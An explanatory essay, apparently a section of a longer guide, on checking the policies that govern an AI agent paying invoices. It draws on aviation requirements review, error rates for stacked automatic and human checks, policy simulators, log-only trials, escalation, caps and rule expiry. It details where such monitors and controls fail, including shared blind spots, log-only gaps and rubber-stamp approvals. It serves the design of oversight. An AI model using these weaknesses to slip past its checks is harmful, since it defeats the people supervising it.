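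Turco, Zanetti and colleagues describe four roles in checking the flight control requirements for the AW609, an aircraft whose rotors tilt so that it can take off like a helicopter (*A Practical Approach for Aircraft Systems Requirements Validation in Compliance with ARP4754*). An originator prepares the requirements, an independent reviewer challenges them, a safety engineer reviews them for hazards, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviews the process. The team and the FAA agreed on a checklist in advance so that different reviewers would cover the same points.

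Turco and colleagues recommend a relatively inexperienced originator, particularly late in a project, because someone who doesn't already know the design asks more questions about it. The independent reviewer should be more expert. An office could copy this by having a new employee go through the payment request before the bookkeeper does. The new employee won't know that the office usually applies spending limits per supplier, so they will ask how the limit works.

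They also reviewed related requirements together rather than one at a time, which made missing and duplicated ones easier to spot. They wrote a short justification for every requirement, although the standard makes this mandatory only for some. A later reader can then tell whether the reason for a rule still holds.

Aviation also has draft guidance, from 2010, on translating requirements into logic. As Brown, Delseny and colleagues describe it in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, it calls for a review or analysis to show that the formal statement is a "conservative representation" of the informal one. This presumably means that the formal statement may be too strong but not too weak. Brown and colleagues add that even a complete proof doesn't rule out a forgotten requirement. Their remedy is to check that the requirements specify an output for every input condition,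 and an input condition for every output. That check is useful for a flight computer, but the invoice policy would pass it, because the gateway already has an output for every payment, even though the output for duplicates is wrong.

These arrangements also have gaps. DeSalvo and Fogarty (2016), in *Safety Issues and Shortcomings With Requirements Definition, Validation, and Verification Processes*, reviewed the industry's methods for the FAA while working at Boeing. They judged that the processes for identifying missing requirements needed improvement. They also found that when an aircraft maker gives a supplier requirements that need breaking down further, each company may assume that the other has validated the result, so neither does. A customer who buys a translator from one company and a payment tool from another could easily have the same problem with euros and cents.

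DeSalvo and Fogarty write that complete requirements must address the interests of operators, maintainers, regulators and end customers. NASA brings customers, system engineers and software engineers together to validate requirements, and requires independent verification and validation for its high-priority, high-risk projects.

### Matching the effort to the stakes

Applying all of these checks to every office policy would be excessive. The division below is a judgement modelled on aviation, where the severity of a failure determines how much checking a requirement gets.

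| Stakes | Example | Checks | Approvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: mistakes are easy to undo | The agent prepares payments and the manager releases them | Solver tests, paraphrase-back and a few cases | The user |
| Medium: mistakes cost money, but somebody can usually recover it | The agent pays invoices up to a weekly cap | All seven steps | The user and a colleague who knows what goes wrong |
| High: mistakes are irreversible, or other people suffer the harm | The agent releases medicines to hospital wards | All seven steps, a translation by a separate team and a long trial | The user, a domain expert and a specialist who didn't write the specification, after hearing from the people affected |

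The stakes depend on what the agent can do, not on how simple the request sounds. The same three invoice rules are low-stakes if a person releases the payments and medium-stakes if the agent does.

### Two checks in a row

Suppose an automatic check examines 1,000 specifications, and a human reviewer then examines those that pass. How many wrong ones remain depends on whether the reviewer notices what the software missed. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

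- 100 of the 1,000 specifications are wrong, and nobody repairs and resubmits the rejected ones.
- The automatic check is paraphrase-back at the rates measured on claimcheck's Lean pairs, so it flags 88.4% of wrong specifications and passes 87.4% of correct ones.
- The reviewer performs like the average programmer in Kaufman and Murali's experiment, rejecting 49% of wrong specifications and approving 73.9% of correct ones.

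With independent errors, the software misses 11.6 wrong specifications and the reviewer misses 51% of those, which leaves about 6.

Few studies measure how often people and software make the same errors, but Anthropic published enough numbers to calculate this for dangerous commands. In its experiment with paid testers, the automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053, but only 6 of the 116 that the automatic check missed. If the errors had been independent, the testers would have refused about 16 of those 116. They caught 5.2% of the commands that the check missed, compared with 13.6% of all commands, a ratio of about 0.38.

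If the same ratio holds for specifications, which is a big assumption, the reviewer catches about 19% of the wrong ones that reach them instead of 49%.

| How the errors are related | Wrong after the automatic check | Wrong after the reviewer | Share of approved specifications that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 12 | 6 | 1.0% |
| Shared as in Anthropic's test | 12 | 9 | 1.6% |
| The reviewer misses everything the software missed | 12 | 12 | 2.0% |
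| Independent, except that 20 of the 100 are omissions neither can see | 29 | 25 | 4.1% |

Even with shared errors, two checks leave far fewer errors than the reviewer alone, who would leave 51. The last row is the most realistic if both checks compare the specification with the request. Of the 25 remaining errors, 20 are omissions. A perfect reviewer of translations would remove only the other 5, while a bookkeeper who thought of half the missing rules would remove 10.

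The two checks also send back about 320 of the 900 correct specifications, 113 because of the software and the rest because of the reviewer. Adding a third check of the same kind would increase that number and might catch very few additional errors.

### A trial run on past data

Some errors are easier to find by running the policy than by reading it. Uber learned this when the owner of an important internal service changed its access policy by accident, and Uber Eats customers could no longer modify their orders. Uber then built a simulator that runs past access attempts through the current and proposed policies before a change takes effect, and lists the attempts that the two treat differently. It keeps 30 days of detailed records and 90 days of coarser ones. The author gets the list in about 30 seconds, and a separate reviewer sees it before approving the change.

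The current policy has to run too, because the decisions in an old log may reflect rules that have since changed. Google Cloud's *Policy Simulator for allow policies* describes a tool that does this for the past 90 days.

Replaying last year's payments would expose the reversed date comparison immediately, because the policy would refuse overdue invoices that the office had paid. A replay is much worse at finding rules that are too weak. The missing rule on duplicates changes nothing in the replay if no invoice arrived twice last year. If one did and the office paid both copies, the policy's decision would still match the records.

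Uber reports that about 10% of its manual policy changes remove access. Many of the other 90% could grant more access than intended, but the simulation starts automatically only for changes that remove access, which are the ones that can cause a visible outage.

Technical limits can hide errors as well. Google's simulator can't evaluate rules with conditions, so it reports the result as unknown. It also fails on more than 5,000 log entries. Uber saves space by keeping each combination of person, action and resource only once, without its time or frequency. Those records are enough to test a rule about who may open a file, but not a limit on a supplier's Friday total or a ban on paying twice, which both depend on how often something happened.

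### Recording decisions without enforcing them

An engine can also test a policy on live requests by recording the policy's decisions without enforcing them. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes this option for its agent gateway. The service counts the requests on which the new policy would have changed the decision, and AWS treats a count that stays at zero as the main signal that enforcement won't block current traffic. The policy's owner can then switch it to enforcement, and back again if necessary. The gateway enforces a new policy by default unless its author selects LOG_ONLY mode.

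This kind of trial could reveal the problem with euros and cents, which a replay of the office's own accounts would miss. The live calls contain the numbers the payment tool receives, so the log would show a Rule 2 violation for a bill of 51 euros.

A count of zero is little help in finding missing rules, though, because a policy that is too weak may also never block anything. AWS also tests each recorded policy only against the active ones, not against other policies in the same trial. Suppose the manager puts all three invoice rules into recording mode, with no other rules in force. The gateway already refuses every payment because nothing permits it, so Rule 2, which forbids large payments, never changes a decision, and its count stays at zero even if the rule is badly written.

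The manager could switch the whole engine to recording mode, which tests the rules together. But then the gateway blocks nothing, so the agent can make any payment during the trial. It would be safer to connect the agent to a stand-in payment tool that only lists the payments, while the manager keeps paying by hand. Even so, the agent runs only on Fridays, so a month's trial covers four or five runs and may not include anything unusual.

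### Stopping to ask

Since no rule can list the cases that nobody foresaw, a policy can instead define the ordinary cases narrowly and send everything else to a person. For the office, an ordinary payment might be one to a supplier it has paid before, at the same bank account, for close to the usual amount. An invoice from an unknown supplier would then go to a person for a decision instead of being automatically paid or refused.

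Policy engines can enforce this, as Rule 2 in the invoice policy does for large payments. Similarly, when an automatic check blocks an action by Anthropic's coding agent, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking for approval for each action.

The guarantee now depends on the approver's answer. A proof can establish that the agent never makes a large payment without approval, but not that the approval was sensible. People also find ways to avoid frequent questions. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 about half of the active users of its command-line tool had written standing permission rules, many of them broad enough to allow practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission questions switched off. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still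 recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

### Caps and expiry dates

A cap on irreversible actions limits the damage from an error even if nobody knows what the error is. If the agent can spend at most C euros each Friday, and somebody notices a mistake after n Fridays, the loss can't exceed n × C. With a cap of 10,000 euros and a month's delay, the most it can lose is about 40,000 euros, whichever rule was wrong. The cap will also delay legitimate bills in an expensive week.

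Dogwood can keep a running total to enforce the cap, but only within a session, and AWS leaves session labeling to the customer's software. If the calendar program crashes halfway through a Friday and restarts with a new label, the total starts again from zero. A separate bank account that holds only one week's money avoids this problem.

Some actions may deserve a flat ban. Anthropic's check never approves sending code or secrets to outside destinations, even if the user asks for it during the session. A user who wants to do this has to leave automatic mode or run the command themselves. The ban is less convenient, and it is too strict for the rare legitimate case.

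Rules can also have an end date, because AWS's policy engine accepts conditions on the current time. End dates belong on rules that permit something. When Rule 1 expires, the gateway refuses payments until somebody renews it, which is annoying but safe. If Rule 2 expired, the agent could make large payments without asking. Renewal may also become another approval that people give without reading.

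### When the intent changes and the tests don't

A specification that matches the intent now may not match it later. *Who Keeps the Spec Honest?* (Eisele, 2026) reports a small case from a shopping-cart program built with Bob, IBM's coding assistant. The design document changed a period from 30 days to 90, but the code stayed at 30. All the old tests still passed because they too expected 30 days. Checking the links between requirements, code and tests would also have found nothing wrong, since every requirement still had its identifier in the right places.

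No test covered a case where the two rules give different results. Suppose the period is how long the shop keeps an abandoned cart. Under both rules, the shop should keep a 10-day-old cart and delete a 100-day-old one. A test with a 60-day-old cart would distinguish the rules, because the shop should delete it under the old rule and keep it under the new one.

Any deliberate change to a rule can be checked against the user's earlier decisions about concrete cases, which should be stored with the rule. At least one of those decisions should change when the rule does. If the manager raises the approval limit from 5,000 to 8,000 euros, a stored case with a supplier total of 6,000 euros should change from "ask" to "pay". If every stored case still passes, either the tests are still using the old rule or nobody has written a case between the two limits.

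Eisele suggests letting the document that requested a change expire once the change is complete and moving the lasting rules into something the team keeps checking, such as a test or policy. The next coding agent may never read the old conversation, but it will see a test fail if it breaks one of the tested rules.

Changes elsewhere can make an approval out of date too. Uber lets reviewers rerun a simulation before approving a change, because other changes to the same resources may have gone through since the last run. Reviewers can also simulate several pending changes together. In the invoice example, a payment tool that switched from euros to cents would break a policy nobody had edited, so a tool update is as good a reason to rerun the cases as a rule edit.
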